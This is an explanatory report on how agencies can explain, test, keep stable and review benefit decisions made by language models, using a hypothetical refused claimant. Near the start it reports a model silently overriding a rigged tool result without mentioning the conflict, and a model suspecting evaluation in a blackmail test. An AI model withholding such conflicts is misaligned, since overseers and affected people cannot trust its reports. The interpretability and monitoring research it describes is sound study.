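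In another test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and an attribution graph supported this. If a benefits system did the same when checking an applicant's income with a calculator, an official who read only the final answer would assume that it came from the calculator.

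But the descriptions also contain many false details. When the model was given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words. The method can also miss evidence outside the words it samples. In a test involving blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the method missed some of these cases because it sampled only 50 words or word parts from responses thousands long.

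Unlike the other methods, inspection doesn't need a hundred runs to deal with randomness. If the agency saved the full text of the run that decided Ana's case, including any reasoning, it can feed that text through the same model and recover the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. It can't do this if it saved only the letter. Two written descriptions of the same activation can still differ, because the model that produces them samples its words at a temperature of 1.

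Even perfect inspection of the model would not explain the random draw that selects each word. If the model answers in one word, its internal activity before that word is the same whether the run refuses Ana or approves her. That activity explains the two words' scores, but software outside the model picks between them. When the model reasons first, inspection can explain more, because researchers can find the sentence where a refusal and an approval first differed and study what made each continuation likely.

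The need for such methods is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a reader to check. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence against dangerous behaviour. An agency that told a tribunal what a model had actually based a refusal on would need at least that much reliability, and would usually have far less expertise than Anthropic.

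Google DeepMind's team changed direction in a similar way, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Others are more hopeful about complete explanations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied individual neurons, the small units that make up a model. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated ideas at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. A model's knowledge of a fact was usually spread over many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

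The tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better "lens", a calculation that identifies the concepts a model represents at intermediate stages. On their tests, it revealed the steps in the model's reasoning more reliably. But those tests involved recalling facts, which is much simpler than weighing a benefits claim, and a list of concepts still falls well short of a reason that Ana could dispute.

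### Which method could the agency use?

| | LIME or SHAP | Repeated counterfactual test | Internal inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ability to run altered files | Ability to run altered files | The model's files, or the provider's help |
| Cost for one case | Hundreds to many thousands of runs | About 200 runs per fact for a margin of 13 points | Few runs, but specialist staff and often an extra trained model |
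| If someone repeats it | Scores move, and close rankings can swap | The rates move within a margin that the agency can state | Activations barely move, but written descriptions can differ |
| What Ana would receive | A ranking that she could easily misread | Two refusal rates that she can compare | A technical account that an expert would have to interpret |

For an agency that rents its model, the repeated counterfactual test is the best of the three. It needs no special access and measures the effect of a change that Ana can picture. LIME and SHAP are more useful for screening a long file to choose which facts to test properly. Inspection is better suited to investigating the whole system, for example after an audit finds an unexplained preference.

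Some evidence suggests that a more elaborate explanation wouldn't help Ana much. In a 2024 survey of explainable generative AI, Schneider cites a comparison of how different explanation methods affected people working with an AI system. Counterfactuals did best and bare probability scores did worst, but their results were only 20 per cent apart. The comparison predates current models and didn't involve benefit claimants.

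With the results of a repeated test, the agency could write to Ana:

> After our AI system refused your application, we ran it through the system another 100 times. The system refused it 70 times and approved it 30. When we removed the mention of your six months of work, it refused 40 times out of 100. Your short work history therefore makes a refusal more likely, by about 30 in 100, although the true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 43. These tests do not show why the system first refused your application, or whether that refusal was correct.

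Current methods can support this statement about the system's tendency, but not "we refused you because of your short work history", which is a claim about what decided a single run. The agency should also list any other facts it tested, or Ana may assume that nothing else in her file counted. It also has to run the tests on the model version that refused her. If the provider has withdrawn that version, the results will apply to its replacement, which may treat six months of work differently.

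## Can the person be told what follows and what to change?

The agency can tell Ana what follows from her refusal where rules determine it, such as how long she has to appeal. It can tell her what to change with the same confidence only if rules also determine the decision. When a language model decides, the agency can describe how a change would affect her chances, but not say that it would have got her the grant. Even when fixed rules determine the decision, language models often write advice that wouldn't work.

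### What the refusal leads to

When an agency ends someone's benefit, the scheme's rules set some of the consequences, such as the date of the last payment, the appeal deadline and the earliest date for a new claim. These dates don't depend on which run of the model produced the decision, so the agency can copy them into the letter and the claimant can check them.

Other consequences depend on a further decision by a model. If Ana asks the agency to reconsider and it runs her unchanged file through the same system, she has a 30 per cent chance of approval. If the agency tells her only that "you can ask us to reconsider", she learns that she has a right to ask but not how likely she is to succeed.

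In 2017 Wachter and colleagues interpreted the GDPR's duty to describe the consequences of automated decisions as requiring only a general overview. An organisation could provide that without telling Ana when her appeal period ends. The paper also found that the GDPR doesn't directly address advice on getting a better result next time, though regulators' guidelines suggested that an insurer might give customers tips on improving the habits that affect their premiums.

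### Recourse from a fixed model

The formal study of recourse, or changes that would reverse a decision, starts from a decision-maker that stays the same. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, search for the cheapest change that would get an applicant approved by a fixed model:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the applicant's facts, a is a change to them, f is the model, and A(x) is the set of changes open to her, which excludes impossible ones such as becoming younger. In their hypothetical refusal notice, an applicant could get credit by going from five credit cards to three, cutting her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or opening both a savings and a retirement account.

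If no permitted change would reverse the decision, the software proves it. Ustun and colleagues show that a linear model, which adds up weighted facts, can leave some people with no recourse if it uses even one fact they can't change, such as age. A lender can also remove recourse by raising its threshold, because changes that used to be enough may no longer be.

Acting on such advice is harder than the formula implies. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who needs a higher income. If he changes jobs to get it, his length of employment falls, and the lender may refuse him again. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that requires income to exceed spending by a fixed amount. An applicant who spends half of every extra pound needs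 a rise twice as large as her shortfall.

### A true reason that doesn't help

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* tested whether language models give useful advice when written rules determine every decision, so that only the explanation can vary. Four of the seven rule systems in the study controlled access to documents, code and computing resources, and the other three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Twenty models produced 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals.

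In one case, a family applying for public housing had net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owned a home suitable to live in. Either fact alone barred the family. Gemma-4-12B, a small open-weight model, explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. A family that acted on this explanation would bring its assets under the limit, reapply, and be refused again because it still owned the home.

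Advice can work only if it cites at least one fact from every ground for refusal. A ground is a minimal set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself, leaving aside what the person is asking for. To remove a ground, the person has to change at least one fact in it. For example, under the food assistance rules, someone who is enrolled at least half-time in higher education and meets no student exemption can be refused, so either leaving the course or meeting an exemption would remove that ground. But the family's two grounds, assets and property, share no facts, so an explanation that cites only one of them can't help.

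When a decision had several grounds, citing only one correct ground almost never gave the person a way to change the outcome in six of the seven systems. In the seventh, which controlled access to a code repository, the grounds depended on the same fact about the user's role, so citing any one of them was enough.

Checking whether the stated reasons were correct didn't distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. For refusals with several grounds, the study checked whether an explanation gave a reason that the rules had actually triggered. This check scored a useful explanation above a useless one 49 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Among explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37 per cent would have left the person still refused if they had acted on the explanation.

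Language models used as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were true, and gave 84 to 89 per cent of explanations one of the top two marks out of five. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna ranked useful explanations above useless ones 97 per cent of the time, but another judge did so only 67 per cent of the time. An agency would therefore need to test its judge before relying on it.

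The models themselves varied widely on refusals with several grounds:

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% to 99% |
| Four open-weight models of 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44% to 97% |
| Eleven open-weight models of 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23% to 70% |

When a refusal had four or more grounds, the frontier models' average fell to 84 per cent. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open-weight models that had scored below 90 per cent. Asking three of the smaller models what the person would need to change made almost no difference. Those three did best, averaging 95 per cent, when the prompt listed every ground the rules had produced.

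Even these rates are generous, because an explanation counted as giving recourse if some change to the facts it cited would have reversed the refusal, whether or not it suggested that change. When the study made the changes proposed in explanations written for the applicant, those changes reversed the refusal in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model, though 11 of the 13 models in that test were small.

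For some refused applicants, there is no useful advice about what to change. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 per cent of the fact combinations with several grounds for refusal included one that was enough for a refusal and that the applicant couldn't be expected to change, such as immigration status. These percentages count every possible combination equally, so they don't describe real claimants. But a letter to someone in that position should state that no change she could reasonably make would help, and the study didn't measure whether models include this.

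A full list of reasons may also conflict with established practice, since US credit guidance advises lenders that giving more than four is unlikely to help an applicant. But an applicant with five independent grounds for refusal could correct the four she was told about and still be refused.

### When the model advises on its own decisions

A language model that makes a decision has no list of grounds to consult, so it has to predict its own behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models do this. Given two to four facts, each model predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The model then suggested changes to reverse its prediction, and the researchers ran the changed case in a fresh session.

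Without further instructions, the models usually suggested changes that worked but were far too large for a person to make. To raise a house's predicted price above the threshold, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 per cent of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually suggested one that was too small. In the income task, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

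Mayne and colleagues reworded one model's task 50 times, and 91 per cent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so randomness wasn't the main cause of the failures. The model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the dividing line. Ana's case is in such a band, so the model could give her poor advice and then an unpredictable answer when she follows it.

Larger models may be better at telling people what change would alter a decision. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to edit short texts so that the model's own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between success and general ability. The results may differ because swapping "terrible" for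 "great" in a film review is easier than finding an exact cut-off for income. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to identify its key reasons first made its edits look more like human reasoning but didn't make them work more reliably.

The facts a model cites may not be the best ones to change either. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models or model settings, which matched invented clients with financial advisers and named the three facts that had mattered most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and ran each version three times. In 58 per cent of cases, changing at least one uncited fact altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential of the three cited facts. Chance would produce some of these cases, because the comparison sets the highest of 15 scores for uncited facts against the lowest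 of three for cited ones. Still, an applicant told to work on the three cited facts could easily miss another that would be more effective to change.

Self-explanations can still be useful. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people who read a model's explanations predicted its answers to changed cases more accurately than people who didn't. An agency could test the changes the model suggests and include in the letter only those that work.

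### Ana's second application

Suppose the agency advises Ana to reapply once she has worked for twelve months. It has to test this advice by repeatedly running the file she would then submit, since deleting her six months of work isn't the same as adding six more. If her refusal rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent in those runs, telling her "with twelve months of work, you would have been approved" would be wrong on four runs out of ten.

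She could also ignore the advice and send the same file again. If each run is independent, the chance of at least one approval in k attempts is 1 − rᵏ, where r is the refusal rate:

| Applications | Unchanged file (r = 0.7) | With twelve months of work (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |

Three unchanged applications would give her a better chance than one improved application, 66 per cent against 60, and she wouldn't have to wait six months. If all three failed, she could then follow the advice, which would bring her overall chance to 86 per cent (1 − 0.7³ × 0.4). The advised change would help, but she would do better to try the unchanged applications first.

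This arithmetic assumes that the agency accepts repeated applications and that the system isn't given the earlier refusals. If the agency had made its system fully repeatable, sending the same file again would produce the same decision, but the agency could run the improved file once and tell Ana exactly what decision that version of the system would produce.

Plečko and colleagues illustrate second attempts with a student who fails an exam, attends office hours as advised, and sits it again two weeks later. Her ability is the same, but her sleep and stress may differ, so the second attempt is related to the first but does not repeat it exactly. Similarly, most of Ana's file would stay the same when she reapplied, but the random draw would be new.

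They build on an earlier definition of recourse as the least demanding change whose probability of success reaches a chosen threshold. Twelve months of work would count as recourse for Ana at a threshold of 50 per cent but not at 90. The agency would have to choose the threshold and should tell her what it is. A higher threshold lowers her risk of wasted effort but usually requires her to do more. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) demonstrates this trade-off with a method that lets the designer set an acceptable failure rate.

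### What the agency could promise

| Sentence in the letter | Could the agency stand behind it? |
|---|---|
| "You have one month to appeal." | Yes, if the rules say so. |
| "With twelve months of work, you would have been approved." | No. The system would still refuse her on 40 runs in 100. |
| "With twelve months of work, our current system would approve an application like yours about 60 times in 100, compared with 30 now." | Yes, within the test's margin of error and for as long as the system stays the same. |
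| "If you reapply by 30 June with twelve months of work, we will approve you." | Only if the agency commits to approving her whatever the system's output. |

The advice in the third sentence can go out of date while Ana is following it. *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who needs a credit score 50 points higher. Raising it may take six months to a year, and the lender may change its criteria in the meantime. The paper defines the reliability of recourse as the probability that someone who takes the recommended action gets the result. In its simulations, people competed for a limited number of places, and the standard rose as some followed their advice and new applicants arrived. Advice stayed reliable over time under only a few sets of assumptions.

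Replacing the model has a similar effect, because advice that works for one model can fail for another that is almost equally accurate (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026). *ElliCE* looks for changes that work across a whole set of such models. It was designed for conventional models, so an agency using a language model would have to approximate it by testing the advice on several versions of the model.

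Wachter and colleagues suggest two stronger guarantees. A deployer could keep the same model for when applicants reapply, or agree by contract to give them the result they want if they meet the stated terms within a set period. Keeping the same model would still leave Ana with a 40 per cent chance of refusal, because the system would sample a new output. Under the contract, the agency would have to approve her if she met the terms in time, even if the system refused her again.

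The agency can make that commitment only if the grant's rules allow it. The commitment would also in effect become a rule, because if twelve months of work is enough for Ana, the agency would struggle to justify refusing someone else with the same file.

Some accurate advice would still be a bad idea to give. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that most methods look for a change in the model's prediction without checking whether anything else improves. If rewording the sentence about her sister's help raised Ana's chance of approval, the agency could truthfully advise her to do it. But her need would be the same, and the advice would expose a fault that the agency ought to fix for everyone.

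### Rewarding people who try again

If the agency allows repeated applications, persistence can matter more than circumstances. Someone with a file exactly like Ana's has a 30 per cent chance of a grant if they give up after one refusal, and a 66 per cent chance if they are prepared to apply three times. Applying again takes time, confidence and sometimes help with forms, which people in hardship may lack. It is hard to say how large this effect would be. The simulations by Fonseca and colleagues, for instance, use an assumed value for people's willingness to act on advice.

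The usual refusal letter makes the inequality worse. Someone who believes her short work history caused the refusal will wait six months, while someone who suspects the system is erratic will apply again the next day. Telling everyone the 30 per cent figure would remove that difference in knowledge, but applicants would still differ in how much time and help they have. It would probably also lead to many more repeat applications.

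When the budget is limited, these extra attempts also affect other applicants. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) criticises research on recourse for usually considering one person and one model, when the organisation may have a limited number of favourable outcomes to give. If the agency has 300 grants and Ana wins one on her third attempt, that grant is no longer available to a first-time applicant.

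The agency could instead rerun every refused file twice and approve anyone who succeeded at least once. Everyone like Ana would have a 66 per cent chance of approval without having to reapply. But if the system wrongly approved an ineligible person on 5 per cent of runs, this policy would raise her chance of approval to 14 per cent. Banning repeat applications unless the facts have changed would stop people from gaining by reapplying, but it would make the first result final for the 70 per cent of people like Ana whom the system refuses.

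## Can the system be built so that its reasons stay fixed?

An agency can keep its reasons fixed if it uses the language model only to extract facts from the file, then applies written rules to those facts to reach a decision. The same extracted facts then always produce the same decision and letter, although the model may extract different facts on different runs. Voting over several runs and training the model to be consistent help less, especially in borderline cases.

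### Letting rules decide

In this design, the model's work ends before the decision:

1. The model reads Ana's application, payslips and bank statements and fills in a form with a fixed list of facts.
2. Ana checks the form and corrects it.
3. Ordinary software applies the scheme's rules to the confirmed facts.
4. The software builds the letter from the rules that applied.

Suppose the scheme has three rules. An applicant's income must be no more than £1,300 a month, her savings must be below £3,000, and she must have worked for at least twelve months. Ana confirms an income of £1,190, savings of £1,800 and six months of work. The software refuses her however often the agency runs it, and the letter reads:

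> You do not qualify because rule 3 requires twelve months of work and you have six. You meet rule 1 (income of £1,190, limit £1,300) and rule 2 (savings of £1,800, limit £3,000).

This explanation is faithful because the rule it names is the one that produced the refusal. The software checks all three rules, so the letter can list every ground for refusal, which language models often fail to do when they write the advice themselves. The agency can also tell Ana that she would qualify with twelve months of work if her other facts and the rules stayed the same. If she disagrees, she can dispute a fact, the way the software applied a rule, or the rule itself.

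### What can still vary

The model may interpret the file differently on different runs. Ana wrote that she gets by with her sister's help. If her sister gives her £150 a month and the model counts that as income, Ana's total rises to £1,340, which is over the limit. For now, that would only add a second reason for refusing her. Once she had worked for twelve months, whether she got the grant would depend on whether the model counted her sister's help as income.

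Small error rates add up across a form. If the model gets each of ten facts on a form right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, about one form in ten contains at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096).

An experiment by Priest gives some evidence on how well models carry facts over. Priest asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite complaints in a standard style while keeping every fact, and two other models then checked a sample. At least one of them flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 6.5 per cent of the texts, but both flagged the same text in only 0.2 per cent, so the true rate is uncertain. Rewriting a complaint is also a different task from filling in a form.

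Ana's check should catch some of these mistakes. She can see that £1,340 is wrong, whereas she couldn't have seen that her phrasing had influenced a model. But people notice a wrong entry more easily than a missing one, so the form should also list what the model didn't find, such as caring responsibilities. Some applicants will confirm the form without reading it, and few will correct a mistake that benefits them. The agency therefore still has to check the evidence, and it shouldn't refuse a later correction just because Ana confirmed the form.

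Open-ended criteria are harder to handle. Suppose a fourth rule requires the applicant to be "in hardship", and the model answers yes or no. That answer can still vary between runs. If an applicant meets the other three rules and the model marks her as in hardship on 30 runs out of 100, she has the same chance of approval that Ana had at the start. If she is refused, the letter can at least tell her which criterion she failed.

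The agency can reduce this variation by replacing "hardship" with narrower questions, such as how much money the applicant has left after rent and whether she is behind on any bills. A similar change made decisions much more consistent in the triage tests by Janiszewski and colleagues. However, narrower questions miss more kinds of hardship.

### What the rules leave out

The obvious objection is that the agency probably chose a language model because it can take account of things a form can't. For example, an applicant with an income of £1,310 might have just paid for her father's funeral. Under the rules, she is ineligible because her income is £10 over the limit. A sensible official would look for a way to help, and a language model given her whole letter might do the same.

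Priest's experiment gives some support to this objection. The standardised complaints were more formal and less emotional than the versions they replaced, and Priest warns that distress can be a sign of a vulnerable customer, which some regulators expect firms to recognise. A form with ten boxes would remove much more. Rigid rules can also be unlawful. In England, a public body with discretion can't apply a policy so strictly that it refuses to listen to anyone with something new to say.

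Priest's systems responded far more strongly to relevant facts than to style, so a language model can weigh a case in ways that fixed rules can't. But some of what the rules remove isn't judgement. When a model refuses Ana 70 times and approves her 30 times on the same file, nothing about her explains the difference. And if the scheme requires twelve months of work, a model that sometimes approves people with six is breaking the rule, even if the result is sympathetic.

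The objection is therefore strongest when lawmakers deliberately left a criterion open, and weak when the rules are already precise. Many schemes contain both kinds of criterion, so an agency can use software to determine income, savings and months of work, and keep judgement for hardship. Whoever judges hardship should read Ana's own letter. Priest likewise recommends using a standardised text only as input to the automated decision and keeping the original for the case record and human review.

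### Taking a majority vote

If the agency wants the model to judge hardship, it can run the model several times and go with the majority. With nine runs, the probability that the majority refuses is:

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9

Here p is the chance of refusal on one run, and C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine runs end in refusal. The table shows the result for different numbers of runs.

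| Chance of refusal on one run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 62% | 69% |
| 70% | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Voting helps least in the cases where the model's answers vary most. To make the more common answer win 95 per cent of the time, the agency would need 15 runs for someone like Ana and about 270 for someone with a 55 per cent chance of refusal. If the two answers are equally likely, no number of runs helps. These figures assume that the runs are independent.

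A vote makes the model's usual answer more likely, whether or not that answer is right. If Ana is entitled to the grant, a nine-run vote raises her chance of a wrongful refusal from 70 to 90 per cent.

It also complicates the letter. Suppose seven of the nine runs end in refusal, and four of those give her work history as the reason, two her savings and one a missing payslip. None of these explanations accounts for the vote on its own. The agency could tell her the result was seven to two, which would give her a rough idea of how close it was, but it would still have to find a reason it was willing to defend.

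Priest tested whether a majority vote across different wordings of the same complaint makes decisions more consistent. The test used 500 complaints, each in 36 versions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every version in three standard styles (plain, formal business and simple everyday), and GPT-4o-mini and the decision model Jev each chose a remedy for all three. With one decision per version, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 4.1 per cent of the time from GPT-4o-mini and 2.3 per cent from Jev. With a majority vote over the three styles, these rates fell to 3.6 and 1.9 per cent. The fall for GPT-4o-mini could be due to chance.

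Averaging the scores looked more effective than voting on the decisions. It reduced variation in the scores by 18 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 19 per cent for Jev. Part of that reduction would occur even if the different styles contributed nothing, because an average of three results varies less than a single result. Priest also averaged Jev's probabilities over all six orders in which the prompt could list the remedies, but disagreement about money fell only from 3.3 to 3.2 per cent. After trying these methods, Priest found "no inexpensive lever that makes individual remedies materially more stable".

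Small gains are to be expected if most disagreement comes from borderline complaints. Even for Ana, a vote of three independent runs would lower the disagreement rate only from 42 to 34 per cent. A vote also can't remove an influence that every run shares, such as the sentence about her sister, which all nine runs of Ana's file would contain.

### Training the model to be consistent

Developers can try to train the inconsistency out of the model instead of combining inconsistent answers. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open-weight model. They used real questions about jobs and investments from sites such as Reddit and Quora, in pairs that differed only in whether the person was male or female.

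Their training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers, scores them, and makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely in future. Each group contained three answers to the male version of a question and three to the female version. The score was:

R = αH + βF, with α + β = 1

H rewards answers that contain a lot of information, and F rewards pairs of answers that contain similar amounts. Prabhune and colleagues measured information by Shannon entropy, which is high when a text uses many different symbols in similar proportions. The table gives the average entropy of the answers before and after 250 training steps. By convention, a difference between the male and female versions is significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

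| Questions | Model | Male | Female | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Original | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Trained | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Original | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | Trained | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps shrank, but neither was statistically significant before training, although the paper calls the original model's deviation significant. The results for individual questions are no more convincing. Of the 51 questions listed, three had a significant gap before training and two had one after, and chance alone would produce two or three. One of the two questions with a significant gap after training, about leaving a government pension for a higher salary, had shown almost no gap before.

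Entropy is also a poor measure for decisions. "Approve, do not refuse" and "refuse, do not approve" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy. A model could therefore get a perfect consistency score while giving Ana opposite answers. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss qualities users care about, and that results may differ for larger models and other kinds of rewording.

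An agency using this approach would have to reward the model both for reaching the same decision on reworded versions of a file and for deciding correctly, because a model that refuses everyone is perfectly consistent. This requires many cases with known right answers, and people may not agree on the answers for an open criterion such as hardship. If they did agree, the agency might be able to write their answers down as rules.

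### Keeping a record of the run

Whichever design the agency chooses, it will sometimes have to show how it reached an old decision. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), point out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The software supplier, the cloud company and the model's developer may each have part of it. Business systems often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out. They often leave out the details in between, such as which version of the model ran, what instructions and documents it received, which settings and cut-offs applied, and what other software did to the answer afterwards.

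To reconstruct Ana's refusal, the agency would need an audit trail with at least these records:

| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Her original file, the extracted facts and her corrections | The model may have misread something |
| The full prompt, with the instructions and retrieved documents | Someone may have updated the policy manual since |
| The exact model version and any system fingerprint | The model's name may now refer to a different version |
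| The temperature, seed, reasoning effort and other settings | The provider may have changed the defaults |
| The full output, with any reasoning and token probabilities the provider discloses | The letter contains only part of what the model wrote |
| Tool results, retries and switches to another model | An income check may have failed on that run |
| The rules, thresholds and later processing steps | Other software may have changed the model's answer |
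| What each official did, and when | An official may have changed the result |
| The letter she received | It may differ from the reasons on file |

An agency that rents its model has to secure some of these by contract, along with notice of any changes. Jankov and Piernot warn that a system may behave differently in autumn than it did in spring tests, and that without version records and change logs it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed decision. Fixing the version for as long as people can appeal would help. But the Austrian dispute over a €10 phone contract went on for more than five years after the customer first won in court, and a rented model may well be gone by then. An agency that runs an open-weight model can keep the files.

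Even with complete records, a replay can produce a different decision from the one recorded. GPT-4o-mini changed some of its decisions on Priest's unchanged texts, with no sign that the model had been updated. At the same rate, replays would make 28 of every 1,000 accurate records appear wrong.

A matching replay can also be weak evidence. If someone had altered Ana's record to say "refused" when the run had approved her, a fresh run would still match the false record 70 per cent of the time. The agency should therefore rely mainly on a log that it made at the time and protected against later changes. A replay is a strong check on that log only if the system is fully repeatable.

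Even an exact replay would prove only that the file led to a refusal. Finding out why would still require testing changed versions of the file. If fixed rules make the decision, the record alone is enough, because anyone can apply the rules to the confirmed facts and work out the refusal by hand.

### What financial supervisors expect

Banks have long had to show supervisors that they understand their models, and Singapore is extending this requirement to generative AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Institutions should meet the first part from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. They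 remain accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them (CNA, 2026, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*).

The draft guidelines included reproducibility and explainability among their controls over an AI system's life cycle. Institutions were to document how they developed a system so that an independent party could "understand and potentially replicate" it and its results, as Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* summarises the text. How much they had to be able to explain depended on the risk, including how far the final decision relied on AI and how much it affected customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* dates the final version's life cycle requirements to October 2028.

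The draft's idea of reproducibility concerned the documentation of how an institution built its system, so it would not necessarily have given a customer a stable answer. A bank could document its model, prompt and tests well enough for an auditor to rebuild the system, but the rebuilt system might reproduce the 70 to 30 split without repeating any particular refusal.

The draft also didn't count tools as AI if their outputs depend only on predefined rules, according to Baker McKenzie. If a bank used a language model to extract facts and fixed rules to decide, the extraction would count as AI. The rules might too, because the draft's definition of an AI system included other components that work alongside a model.

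US supervisors, by contrast, have left generative AI and AI agents out of their new guidance on model risk because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Three federal banking agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 version, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI.

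The guidance also excludes fixed rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a US bank used a language model to extract the facts and simple rules to make the decision, the guidance might therefore cover neither part, though it would cover a conventional credit score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still require the bank to give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons, but this guidance wouldn't explain how to check that the model had read her file correctly.

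## When is human review needed, and does it work?

An official should decide Ana's case if a wrong refusal could do lasting harm or if the grant's rules require judgement. She should also get a review whenever she asks for one. But review is a weaker safeguard than the drafters of many laws assumed. In a 2026 experiment, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from a chatbot gave the right answer about half as often as caseworkers who saw no suggestion.

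### A new decision or a signature

A compensating control is a safeguard used when a system can't meet a requirement directly. Here, the agency must explain why it refused Ana instead of approving her. The system can't supply that reason, because it can either approve or refuse the same file. An official can supply one if he reads the file, applies the rules and reaches his own decision. He might refuse her because she hasn't worked the twelve months the scheme requires. His decision replaces the system's, so the agency no longer has to explain the random draw, and Ana can dispute his reason.

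If the official only reads the system's letter, sees nothing wrong and signs it, Ana gets the same explanation as before with his signature added. An official who does more than this can send her an identical letter, so she can't tell which kind of review she got. The agency can tell only if it records what the official read and when he decided.

Organisations often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites research by Crootof and colleagues on the roles people play in automated systems, which include correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. A reviewer can fill one of these roles without filling another. For example, an official who signs 200 letters a day can take responsibility for all of them but won't correct many.

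### Before the decision and after it

The ICO's draft guidance distinguishes human involvement, which happens before the organisation applies a decision, from human review, which happens afterwards. The ICO calls this review "human intervention".

| | Human involvement | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases | Every decision of that kind | Those where the affected person asks |
| Legal effect | The decision is no longer solely automated, so the safeguards in Article 22C don't apply | It is one of those safeguards |
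| Why spot checks aren't enough | The decisions nobody checks have no human involvement | The affected person has to be able to start the review |

Similar tests apply to human involvement in a decision and to human review afterwards. In both cases, the person should have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, be suitably trained in the system's limits and risks, and understand the data behind the decision. The organisation should record what the person did. For a review, the ICO also expects the reviewer to have the original facts and consider any new evidence. The organisation must act on a request for review within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

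Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), because a designer can't change the outcome of a particular case. Typing in the applicant's data doesn't take a decision out of the rules on automated decisions either. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), an Austrian court considering whether a process was solely automated gave weight to training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny, record-keeping and discussing the outcome with the person affected.

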